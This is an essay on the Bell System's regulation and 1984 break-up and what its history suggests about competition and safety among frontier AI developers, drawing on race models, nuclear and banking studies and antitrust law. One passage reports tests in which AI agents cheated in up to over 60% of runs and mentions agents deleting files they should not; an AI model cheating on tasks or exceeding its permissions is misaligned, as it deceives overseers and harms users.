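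The FCC also relied on AT&T for technical advice that, in at least one case, the company apparently didn't believe. When a company called Datran applied to build a national digital network, AT&T objected that Datran had shown no need for it and that the plan was highly questionable. *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981), an interim ruling in the antitrust case that led to the break-up, cited internal documents in which AT&T had described the same plan as "carefully planned" and "well financed" and had recommended a strategy of delay. Judge Harold Greene had not yet heard all of AT&T's defence, and he held that its other objections to competitors were legitimate lobbying.

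### Why one company could be easier to watch

With AT&T, the FCC at least knew where to send its questions. In 1938 it still could not classify about 150 telephone companies, most of them small, because it had been unable to get information about them. A million pages from AT&T were hard to digest, but they came from one company that kept the same kind of accounts everywhere.

Uniform accounts also let regulators compare one Bell company with another. In the 1970s review, the FCC's staff noticed that maintenance costs were rising much faster at some operating companies than at others. This was a good reason to ask whether the expensive ones were wasting money. Maintenance was the largest interstate operating expense, at about $1.3 billion in 1972, and the FCC found that AT&T had not "in any sense" justified this expense. But the comparisons didn't prove waste, so the FCC allowed the full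 amount. The judge who heard the case doubted that anyone on the staff knew enough engineering, accounting and management to understand the subject. Three or four frontier AI developers would likewise be easier to inspect than three hundred, provided the inspectors understood what they were reading.

Subscribers had less reason to complain than regulators did. In the 1930s Time magazine called AT&T probably "the best run and most benevolent" of the country's monopolies. At the break-up, many people wrote to Judge Greene to object that the old company had given them excellent service at a fair price, including in remote areas. In the following years, consumers paid more and reported less satisfaction with their service, although the network stayed very reliable. A company with a weak regulator can still provide good service if it is proud of its work and has little to gain from cutting corners.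 Greene credited Bell's managers with mostly not abusing their position, but pointed out that nothing guaranteed their successors would show the same restraint.

### The 1974 suit

By the early 1970s AT&T had competitors able to challenge it legally. One was MCI, which had begun with a private-line service between Chicago and St. Louis. MCI needed Bell's local lines at both ends of every call, and complained that AT&T was using its control of those lines to hold MCI back. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers had wanted to bring another case against AT&T since the mild settlement of 1956, and Attorney General William Saxbe was eager to restore the department's reputation after Watergate. The department filed its antitrust suit against AT&T on 20 November 1974.

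The government's main accusations were that AT&T had kept competing long-distance companies from connecting to its local networks, kept competitors' equipment off its lines, and steered the operating companies' purchases to Western Electric. The government wanted to separate both Western Electric and the operating companies from AT&T.

Legal disputes stopped the exchange of evidence for two and a half years, and the trial didn't start until January 1981. The government called nearly 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250. In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence, unless AT&T could refute it, showed many violations over a long period.

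The Reagan administration, which took office within days of the trial's opening, was divided over the suit. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed it, and AT&T's lawyers put into evidence a Defense Department paper arguing that a break-up would threaten military communications. The Commerce Department thought the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. A task force that included both departments, but not the Justice Department, advised the president to have the case dropped.

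The military had a real interest in the network, but its opinion was not entirely independent. In *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, the opinion on the settlement, Greene (1983) notes that AT&T had written the Secretary of Defense's 1950s letter opposing the separation of Western Electric. A government department that depends on a company for important work may know more about the company than the regulator does, but it also has a reason to protect the company.

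This time the decision was up to William Baxter, a law professor who had become head of the antitrust division. He promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". Attorney General William French Smith backed him, mainly to keep other departments out of the Justice Department's business.

### Baxter's argument

Baxter objected to combining a business whose prices were controlled with one whose prices were not, because he thought that regulation itself gave such a company reasons to monopolize. He did not oppose large companies in general.

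Suppose a company provides local telephone service at prices a commission sets, and also sells office switchboards in an open market. If it moves $10 million of the switchboard division's costs into the local telephone accounts, the commission will let it raise local rates enough to collect another $10 million. The company can keep that money, or use it to charge less than competing switchboard sellers until they leave the market. An unregulated monopoly would gain nothing by moving the costs, because it can already charge local callers whatever they will pay, and relabelling a cost doesn't make them willing to pay more.

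A company whose local profits are capped may also refuse to connect another company's better switchboard, because it can earn more on its own switchboards than on the line. Without the cap, it could connect the better switchboard and charge more for the line.

This explains much of what AT&T did, but only if the regulator failed to notice. Watzinger and Schnitzer call Bell's incentive to exclude competitors debatable, because well-designed regulation should have prevented it. The record of the cost cases suggests the FCC could not have prevented it. Two former heads of the FCC bureau that supervised AT&T testified at the trial that the agency had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company.

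No AI developer has this incentive now, because no regulator sets its prices. A law that guaranteed developers a return on approved safety costs would create it.

### The settlement

AT&T's managers expected to lose in Greene's court and no longer hoped that Congress would pass a law in their favor. They were also eager to sell computers, which the 1956 decree prevented. On 8 January 1982 they agreed to give up the local operating companies and keep Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance business. In return, the government lifted the 1956 restrictions. The local companies had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could not make equipment or carry long-distance calls. Most newspapers called the settlement a victory for AT&T, which had kept the parts it considered most valuable.

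Greene considered two other remedies. Separating Western Electric and Bell Laboratories from AT&T would have left AT&T in control of the local lines, which competitors needed, and might have damaged the research. A detailed court order against bad conduct would have required a large permanent staff to enforce it, in effect a second FCC inside the courts, and Greene saw no reason to expect that staff to do better than the FCC had. The break-up removed the motive for bad conduct, because a local company that made no switchboards had nothing to gain from keeping anyone's switchboard off its lines. Regulators therefore no longer had to catch local companies blocking equipment.

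Greene approved the settlement in August 1982 after some changes, one of which let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages. The twenty-two companies became seven regional ones on 1 January 1984.

### More patents, from more companies

The newly independent companies soon began buying more from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of the equipment they and AT&T bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. In 1938 Walker had been unable to prove that the Bell companies were buying from Western Electric for the wrong reasons. The fall in Western Electric's share is better evidence of this than anything in his report, although some of the new suppliers may have had products that didn't exist earlier.

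Watzinger and Schnitzer measured what happened to innovation by sorting patents into narrow technical groups. They counted a group as affected by the break-up if Bell had received at least five patents in it from 1965 to 1974, which gave them 232 groups. They compared these with 6,144 groups where Bell had been less active, always within the same broader class of technology, so that they would not mistake a general boom in electronics for an effect of the break-up. There were 75 of these classes. The estimate for each class was

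**(change in Bell's groups since 1981) − (change in the other groups since 1981)**

From 1982 to 1990, there were on average 14.2 additional patents per class each year. Across 75 classes, that comes to 1,065 a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

| Outcome after the break-up | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All patents in Bell's technologies | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
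| The same, without Bell's own patents | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Patents of Bell and its successors | −23.9% | −32.8% to −14.9% |
| Their most-cited patents | +37.1% | 29.9% to 44.5% |
| Variety of approaches in Bell's technologies | +8.9% | |

The last row shows how many of the small subdivisions in each group had at least one new patent in a given year. For example, connecting computers in a loop and connecting them in a star around a central point are separate subdivisions. The wording of new patents in Bell's fields also became less similar to that of earlier ones. Other companies seem to have been trying things that Bell had not.

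About 63% of the additional patents came from companies that already held patents, most of them in the same class of technology. These companies had the skills before 1982 and presumably lacked customers, which fits the government's complaint.

The comparison looks sound on the whole. The two sets of groups followed nearly the same path from 1970 until the settlement, and research spending in the telecommunications industry also jumped afterwards, so companies weren't just patenting more of what they already did. But the interval is wide. The settlement also separated the local companies, guaranteed equal access and let AT&T into new businesses all at once, and we can't tell from patent counts how much each change contributed.

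The estimates for Bell are weaker because they cover a single company. Watzinger and Schnitzer built an artificial Bell from companies whose patenting had followed a similar path up to 1981: 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mixture. The government dropped its long antitrust case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If that led IBM to patent more, the comparison overstates how much Bell's patenting fell because of the break-up.

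A most-cited patent here is one in the top tenth of its field for its year by citations. Before the break-up, about 42.5 of Bell's 449.5 patents a year were most-cited. That is 9.5%, roughly the share expected in a random sample and surprisingly ordinary for such a famous laboratory. The increase after the break-up suggests that Bell had been patenting many minor inventions and stopped. Watzinger and Schnitzer also see in it a monopoly's usual reluctance to replace products that still earn money, as with the answering machine.

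These results do not apply directly to AI. The break-up worked by splitting off a facility that competitors could not do without, and in an article on the study, Schnitzer and Watzinger say that any lesson for today's technology companies depends on whether those companies control a similar facility. Cloud computing is the nearest candidate in AI. A break-up on Bell's model might separate Google's data centres from its Gemini models, but it would do nothing to Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent their computers from others. The results also concern the amount and variety of innovation. More innovation was good for anyone who wanted better telephones, but someone who thinks AI is already developing too fast could take the same results as an argument for leaving a monopoly alone.

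### What happened to the physics

Patents are a poor measure of basic research, which mostly produces published papers. A physicist who explains why electrons get stuck at the surface of a crystal may patent nothing, while the companies that use the explanation may patent a great deal twenty years later. Watzinger and Schnitzer's data end in 1990, six years after the break-up. If Bell had stopped doing basic physics in 1984, its count of important patents might have remained high for years.

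Research at Bell Laboratories continued after the break-up. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that work done there between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. This is good evidence against the prediction that a break-up would destroy the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the new arrangement could support such work, because the period begins two years before the separation and many of the scientists had been hired and equipped with subscribers' money.

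Greene had expected research to continue because Bell Laboratories would still belong to a manufacturer whose largest potential customers were the local companies. But those companies no longer paid AT&T a licence fee, and by 1986 they were buying more than 40% of their equipment from other suppliers. AT&T now had to fund physics research from businesses that faced competition.

The decline was slow. In 1996 AT&T put its equipment business and most of Bell Laboratories into a separate company, Lucent Technologies. Lucent's sales collapsed with the rest of the telecommunications industry after 2000, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the merged company withdrew from basic physics and semiconductor research, the work that had produced the transistor, to concentrate on areas with a quicker payoff, such as networks and software.

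That was twenty-four years after the break-up, so other causes could have contributed. American companies in many industries cut back on basic research over the same period, including some that had never held a monopoly. If the Bell System had survived, regulators might also have stopped subscribers' money from going to physics, as California's commission had already begun to do in 1979. The break-up probably made the decline more likely but not inevitable.

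## Whether rivalry lowers safety investment

After its break-up, AT&T had to pay for physics research out of businesses that faced competition, and its successors eventually gave that research up. Competition could reduce safety work at AI developers in the same way. If a developer spends three more months testing a finished model, its customers may move to a competitor before the model comes out. A company with no close rival would lose three months of sales but keep its customers.

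The case for competition is that a developer will lose these same customers to a rival if its model does something terrible. New York's telephone subscribers had no other company to switch to in 1969, and New York Telephone raised its maintenance spending only after service had broken down.

Both arguments can be true, because a developer can lose customers by being late or by being unsafe. Some invented numbers help show when each effect is larger.

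### A race between two developers

Suppose the first developer to release a certain kind of model earns 100. If the model causes a serious accident, the developer loses the 100 and a further 50 in damage to its own business. Careful work costs 3 and leaves a 2% risk of an accident, while careless work leaves a 10% risk. A developer with no rivals can expect:

**Careful: 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 − 3 = 94**

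**Careless: 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 50 = 85**

The lone developer chooses to be careful purely out of self-interest. Now suppose two equally good developers are racing. If both take the same amount of care, each has an even chance of winning. But carelessness saves time, so a careless developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The loser earns nothing and bears no accident loss, though a careful loser has still spent 3 on care.

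| What a developer can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 45.5 | 16.4 |
| If it is careless | 68 | 42.5 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless. Each then expects 42.5, compared with 45.5 if both were careful, and the risk of an accident is 10% instead of 2%. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be careful, if each could trust the other to keep it.

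The 80% figure isn't essential, because against a careful rival, carelessness is the better choice once it raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The assumption that the winner takes everything matters much more. Suppose instead that both developers sell their own models and bear their own accident risks, and that the first to finish gets 55 of the 100 while the other gets 45. Care then has a higher expected payoff than carelessness, whether the rival is careful (45 versus 42.7) or careless (42.1 versus 40).

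Rivalry is therefore dangerous mainly when being first is worth a lot. Being first may not be worth a lot in the market for everyday AI models, since followers arrive within months and still find customers. But a developer that expects its next model to speed up its own research could see much more value in being first.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

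This supports the argument for having fewer developers, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation can help in some circumstances. They say the same of limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves in advance, and a cautious public developer that joins the race.

Competitors can also be too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may hold back so that it can learn from a rival's experience with a risky technology. If several companies do this, too few enter. Companies are more likely to do the opposite, releasing too early to gain the advantage of being first, when their technologies are more alike.

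### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

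A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

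**s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that can skip safety precautions to improve their chance of building AI first. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds a rival winning, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ and e both at 1, the model puts the risk of disaster at 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A higher μ makes the race safer because cutting corners does less to help a team win.

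Information usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these risks when μ is 1 and e is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes more risk when the second team is closer behind. AI developers are probably closest to this public case, since anyone can look up a competitor's test scores soon after a release.

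Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams in most situations. Their model can't test whether a monopoly would be safe, though, because it assumes that the only downside of precautions is losing ground to rivals. In the model, a team without rivals would therefore take every precaution. A real monopoly would have to pay for its precautions, as the developer in the invented example did.

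### When to stop

A monopoly can also develop a risky technology too far. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the company that is ahead, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Once both have stopped, they keep earning profits without further risk.

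Even a monopolist accepts some risk here. It keeps going until the proportional gain in profit from going a little further no longer exceeds the added risk of losing everything. If two rivals can each see immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as the monopolist would, but neither will go past a certain limit.

In one of the examples, that limit comes at the time t when

**β + γ ÷ 2 = λ₀ × e^(κt)**

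Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the disaster rate, which starts at λ₀ and grows with the technology. On the left-hand side, β is the gain from having a better product and γ/2 is the gain from taking customers away from an equal rival. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, two rivals can go on until t is about 3.5. A company whose rival never got started already has most of the customers, so it would stop at about 1.9, when the disaster rate is roughly half what it is at 3.5.

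At the rivals' limit, 0.5 of the 0.8 on the left comes from taking each other's customers, a gain neither company could make if both stopped together. Fudenberg and Koh begin by citing the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too.

If it takes a long time to find out that a rival has stopped, both companies may keep going until disaster is certain, because the first to stop would fall behind while the danger continued. A company that thinks its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop. Detection helps once it is fast enough, but at middling levels of trust, smaller improvements in speed can make things worse, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

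Information about rivals has nearly opposite effects in these two models. In the older one, teams learn how capable their competitors are and take more risks to beat them. In the newer one, they learn whether a competitor has stopped, which makes it safer for them to stop too. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer had halted training without publishing how capable its AI system was.

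### Customers who notice

In the invented race, customers could not tell which developer was careful. Suppose they can, and prefer the careful one, so that a careless developer wins only 30% of the time against a careful one. Against a careful rival, being careful is then worth 45.5 and being careless 25.5. Against a careless rival, the values are 64.9 and 42.5. Being careful is worth more in both cases, so both developers choose it without any agreement.

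The lone developer has less incentive to take care if its customers are captive. It preferred care, worth 94, to carelessness, worth 85, because an accident would make it lose the whole prize of 100. If its customers complained but went on paying, it would lose only 50. Care would then be worth 96 and carelessness 95, so if care cost 5 instead of 3, the developer would choose carelessness.

The argument for competition therefore depends on what customers can observe and whether they care about it. In Gray Swan's tests, agents from different developers cheated in anywhere from under 1% to over 60% of runs, so they differ enough for customers to choose between them. A bank has good reason to avoid an agent that deletes files it shouldn't, but less reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger design a weapon.

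Whether rivalry lowers safety investment also depends heavily on how developers earn their money. CNAS (2026), a US national security think tank, points out that AI companies' commercial strategies may lead their users to demand more safety or less. Hospitals, for example, will probably demand more safety from a developer than buyers of entertainment will.

### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

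In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) separates the company that makes a model from the companies that build products with it. One provider supplies the model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the reputational damage or fines. The provider can train the model on more safety data, which helps every agency, and each agency can do some safety training of its own that helps only itself.

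An agency keeps adding safety data until the last piece costs as much as it saves. If the provider has done no extra safety training, this happens at roughly

**k = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))**

Here b is the cost of the mistakes that more training could remove, β is how quickly training removes them, λ is the price of the data, and A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has not gained them. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit.

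This doesn't mean that more competition produces safer products. The figures below use the paper's formulas, with β set to 1 and moderately similar products across firms. They are indexed so that 100 is the amount each firm invests when there are two firms.

| Competing firms | Safety investment by each firm | Investment that would maximize industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
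| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten firms, each invests twice as much in safety as would maximize the firms' combined profit, but a third less than when there were only two, because each sells less and so saves less by avoiding accidents. A traveller choosing an agency cares how safe the chatbot is, not whether the agencies could have made more money with a less safe one.

The provider has the opposite problem from the agencies. Its safety training helps all of them, but it gets back only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates with each one. The agencies would pay for more safety training if they negotiated together, but they don't, so the provider may invest too little. Its return grows with the number of agencies, however, and if there are enough of them it may do so much safety training that they stop doing any of their own.

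Frontier developers are the providers in this model, so the result about competition applies to their customers, the agencies, and not to the developers themselves. Tsoy briefly considers several competing providers and expects their fees to fall but their safety investment to stay the same. This result holds only if agencies find it hard to switch providers. If switching is easy, providers cut their prices until none of them earns anything from serving agencies. AI developers' customers can often switch easily, which makes this the weaker part of the argument. The option of using an open-weight model also leaves safety investment unchanged as long as agencies stay with the provider. If they used the open-weight model, total investment would generally be lower, because they would lose the provider's safety training.

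Tsoy finds that a regulator can raise investment by setting a minimum level of safety, though a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change only the fees, since the provider would charge the agencies for the extra risk.

The model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, fairly small mistakes that become steadily rarer with more training, and the firms that make them bear much of the cost. It is a reasonable guide to chatbots that give bad advice, but it is of little use for analyzing an AI system that helps someone attack a power grid.

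### Harm to outsiders

The lone developer that has chosen to be careful could spend another 5 to cut the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer 150, including the loss of the prize, and people outside the company 1,000.

**Gain to the developer: 0.01 × 150 = 1.5**

**Gain to everyone: 0.01 × 1,150 = 11.5**

The developer declines the precaution because it would pay 5 to gain 1.5. It can easily afford the precaution and has enough time to take it, but almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Two rival developers wouldn't buy it either. Having fewer competitors may give a developer room to be careful, and having more may bring it customers who insist on care, but neither makes it pay for harm to outsiders.

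In this example rivalry still makes outsiders worse off, because two careless developers impose an expected loss of 100 on them, while the lone developer imposes 20. That loss would fall to 10 if the lone developer bought the precaution it refused.

If a court made the winner of the race cover the 1,000, both rivals would choose to be careful, and the lone developer would buy the extra precaution. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it could lose at most 200 besides the prize, a developer with a careful rival would again do better by being careless (56 against 44).

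The risk of a disaster that would ruin the developers themselves makes them careful only if the disaster would be very large. When only the winner suffers from an accident, a developer with a careless rival prefers care once the loss exceeds about 617. The threshold rises to about 1,775 when an accident hurts both developers equally, because a careful developer would probably suffer from its rival's accident anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an even worse case, in which the rewards for winning are so large that rivals race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

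### Nuclear plants after price control

The best evidence from another industry comes from American nuclear power. Until the late 1990s, most reactors belonged to utilities whose prices were regulated much like the Bell System's. Over the next few years, as states opened their electricity markets, the utilities sold about half the reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

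Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that stayed under price control. This removes the effect of industry-wide trends, such as better equipment. The comparison also accounts for reactors' size and technology, because those that were sold might have differed from the start.

The measures were unplanned power changes caused by a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All improved after the sales, relative to the reactors that stayed with utilities. Hausman (2014), in a summary for the London School of Economics, calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare, but finds no sign that safety got worse. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, which could have created more opportunities for unsafe events.

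Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor became more expensive to own. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so a company that sells its power at market prices loses a lot of profit each day it is shut. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a shutdown costs its owner $480,000 a day. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to avoid shutdowns.

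The improvement may have been smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method for unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results leave the improvement uncertain and don't show that competition made reactors dangerous.

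Results from other countries are less encouraging for competition, though they concern reliability, not safety. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the comparison to reactors in 38 countries. Opening electricity markets coincided with large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest ones or none elsewhere. An older study had credited France's national monopoly with making its reactors more reliable than American ones, because it used standard designs and could apply what it learned at one plant to all the others. But from 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%.

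Evidence from other industries is similar. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power that found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, and long-term safety improvements in the two transport industries. University of Wisconsin–Madison research on deregulated industries found that competition sometimes led companies to spend more on maintenance. But railways and British electricity companies cut staff sharply, which raised concerns about tired workers and overtime.

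The nuclear study is closer to the question about AI than most of the telephone record, because it compares price control with competition and measures safety directly. But no owner could win the market by switching on a new reactor before a rival did, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company loses its lead by being cautious. It also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most. Hausman assumes that fewer small incidents mean a lower risk of a large one.

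Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strong safety regulator. An unsafe reactor cost its owner money partly because the regulator could shut it down. Congress is still only considering bills to create a regulator with that power over AI models. Hausman adds that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, since its owner has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

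### Banks with less to lose

Banking provides evidence for the other side. The US government has insured bank deposits since the 1930s, so depositors have little reason to check what their bank does with their money. This should encourage reckless lending, yet serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition explained the timing.

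For decades, regulation had protected banks from competitors, which made the right to run a bank valuable. Economists call this charter value, and a bank loses it if it fails. Suppose a safe loan would earn a bank 10. A risky loan would earn 40 half the time and cause the bank to fail the other half, with deposit insurance covering what it owes its depositors. If V is the charter value, the risky loan is worth

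**0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × V**

A bank with a charter worth 100 would expect to lose 30 on the risky loan, so it makes the safe one. If competition cuts the charter's value to 10, the owners have less to lose, so the bank would expect to gain 15 from the same risky loan and would choose it instead.

Keeley's data, described in an earlier 1988 version of the study, covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with more market power held more capital as a cushion against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk considered them safer. This fits the idea that competition made banks riskier, but market power wasn't distributed at random, and better managers could have made a bank both more profitable and more cautious. Later studies of whether a falling charter value increases risk have had mixed results.

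The findings on banks and reactors can be reconciled, because companies in both industries seem to have been more careful when an accident or failure would have destroyed more of their future profit. Competition made accidents more expensive for a reactor's owner, since every day of shutdown meant lost sales, but it reduced what a bank's owners would lose in a failure by making the bank less valuable.

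This could work either way for AI developers. Anthropic's shareholders would lose a great deal if an accident closed the company, but its value depends on profits it hasn't yet earned. If they came to believe that competition would prevent those profits, Anthropic would have less reason to be careful. A developer that has fallen behind and is running out of money may already be like Keeley's weaker banks, with little to lose and a lot to gain from a gamble.

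A monopoly would have the largest future profits, but it might lose little of them after an accident if its customers could not switch to another company. On this reasoning, the safest company would be one that earns good profits and would lose them if it caused harm.

### Evidence from AI itself

There is much less evidence about AI developers. The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published for governments in January 2025, warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to spend less time and money on managing risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing, and that many of the possible harms fall on other people. It gives the example of a model that makes fake intimate images, which harm the victims and may cost the developer nothing.

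The 2026 report describes countries as facing a similar choice, since a government may hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other governments won't do the same. It also finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, which would be unlikely if competition always lowered standards. But there is little evidence yet on how well those measures work over time.

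The newer studies by Fudenberg and Koh, Tsoy, Choi and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are all mathematical models. They help identify which facts matter, such as how much a developer gains by being first and how quickly it would notice that a rival had stopped, but they don't measure those facts. Gray Swan's results are measurements, but they compare developers that all face strong competition, so they can't show what the same companies would do with less of it.

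A study like Hausman's would need a measure of safety effort that is comparable across developers and over time. Spending is unsuitable because companies count it differently. The number of days between the end of a model's training and its release might be better, since a developer can't easily relabel it. If developers published this figure, a researcher could check whether they shorten their testing just after a competitor releases a stronger model. Shorter testing could also mean that testers had become faster, so the researcher would need to know which tests the developer had dropped.

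## The 1921 telephone exemption and the 2026 plans to slow AI together

Antitrust law may stop frontier AI developers from agreeing to slow down together, even if each would slow down if its rivals did. The law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will sell, or when, and a joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. Congress can exempt an industry, as it did for telephone companies in 1921, and Anthropic has asked for a much narrower exemption for AI.

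### The Willis–Graham Act

By 1921 officials had reinterpreted the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T's promise to limit its purchases of competitors, until little of it was left. Many independent telephone companies also wanted to sell. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes a House committee that found "nothing to be gained" from having telephone companies compete in the same town.

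The Willis–Graham Act, which the U.S. Congress (1921) passed that June, is a single paragraph. It set out four steps for a merger or purchase:

1. The companies applied to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).
2. The ICC held a public hearing and notified the governor and the telephone regulator of each state where the property lay.
3. It decided whether the deal would benefit the people receiving the service and was in the public interest.
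4. If so, it issued a certificate, and any federal law that made the deal unlawful no longer applied.

The states kept their existing powers over telephone companies. The Act did not mention prices, and it gave the ICC no explicit power to attach conditions or to undo a merger that turned out badly.

From 1921 to 1934, the ICC approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, or 99%, according to History of Computer Communications and Broadband Breakfast. ICC Commissioner Frank McManamy told the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, in hearings printed as *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), that the ICC had received 285 applications and decided all but one, which the applicant withdrew. That total probably includes mergers that didn't involve AT&T. The Center for American Progress reports that the ICC had approved AT&T's purchase of 223 of 234 companies by 1924. That is still 95%, but it is hard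 to reconcile with only three refusals by 1934.

Companies may not have applied for mergers they expected the ICC to reject, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the ICC was careless. But McManamy also told the senators that the ICC's telephone and telegraph work had been "rather light".

AT&T's own figures, which History of Computer Communications reproduces, give a better idea of what the Act changed:

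| Years | Rule for AT&T's purchases | Telephones bought | Telephones sold | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1917 | Kingsbury Commitment, loosely interpreted | 220,898 | 43,099 | 44,450 |
| 1918–1920 | Sell as many as it bought | 202,521 | 190,319 | 4,067 |
| 1921–1934 | ICC approval | 1,118,447 | 150,677 | 69,126 |

After 1921, AT&T bought only slightly more telephones per year than in the previous three years, but it almost stopped selling them. The rule officials introduced in 1917, which required AT&T to balance purchases with sales, had therefore limited the company for a while, although the two were already out of balance by 1920.

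Purchases explain only part of AT&T's growth. From 1921 to 1934, it gained a net total of about 970,000 telephones through purchases, or 7% of the nearly 14 million in the country in 1921. Its share rose by 19 percentage points, from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939. Some of the remainder came from growth at exchanges it had already bought, and the Depression reduced the number of independent telephones by about a million.

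### What the public got in return

People in towns with two telephone companies no longer had to pay both to reach everybody. By 1934 F. B. MacKinnon, president of the independents' association, could name only Philadelphia as a place where exchanges still competed. He told the Senate committee that local telephone service was a natural monopoly, though he wanted separate companies to survive elsewhere so that people could compare them.

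The public got very little federal control over prices. The ICC had never valued the telephone companies' property, which a regulator must do to set a rate base, because Congress hadn't given it enough money. MacKinnon explained that 98% of calls stayed within one state, so complaints about prices went to the state commissions. But Delaware, Iowa and Texas had no commission with control over telephone companies.

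AT&T's purchases in 1921 had alarmed the independents, so in June 1922 it also promised MacKinnon in a letter that it would buy a company only when the convenience of the public demanded it. AT&T bought 26,341 telephones in 1922 and 124,611 in 1923. Congress had replaced a crude numerical limit with a public interest test, which AT&T could nearly always pass.

### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

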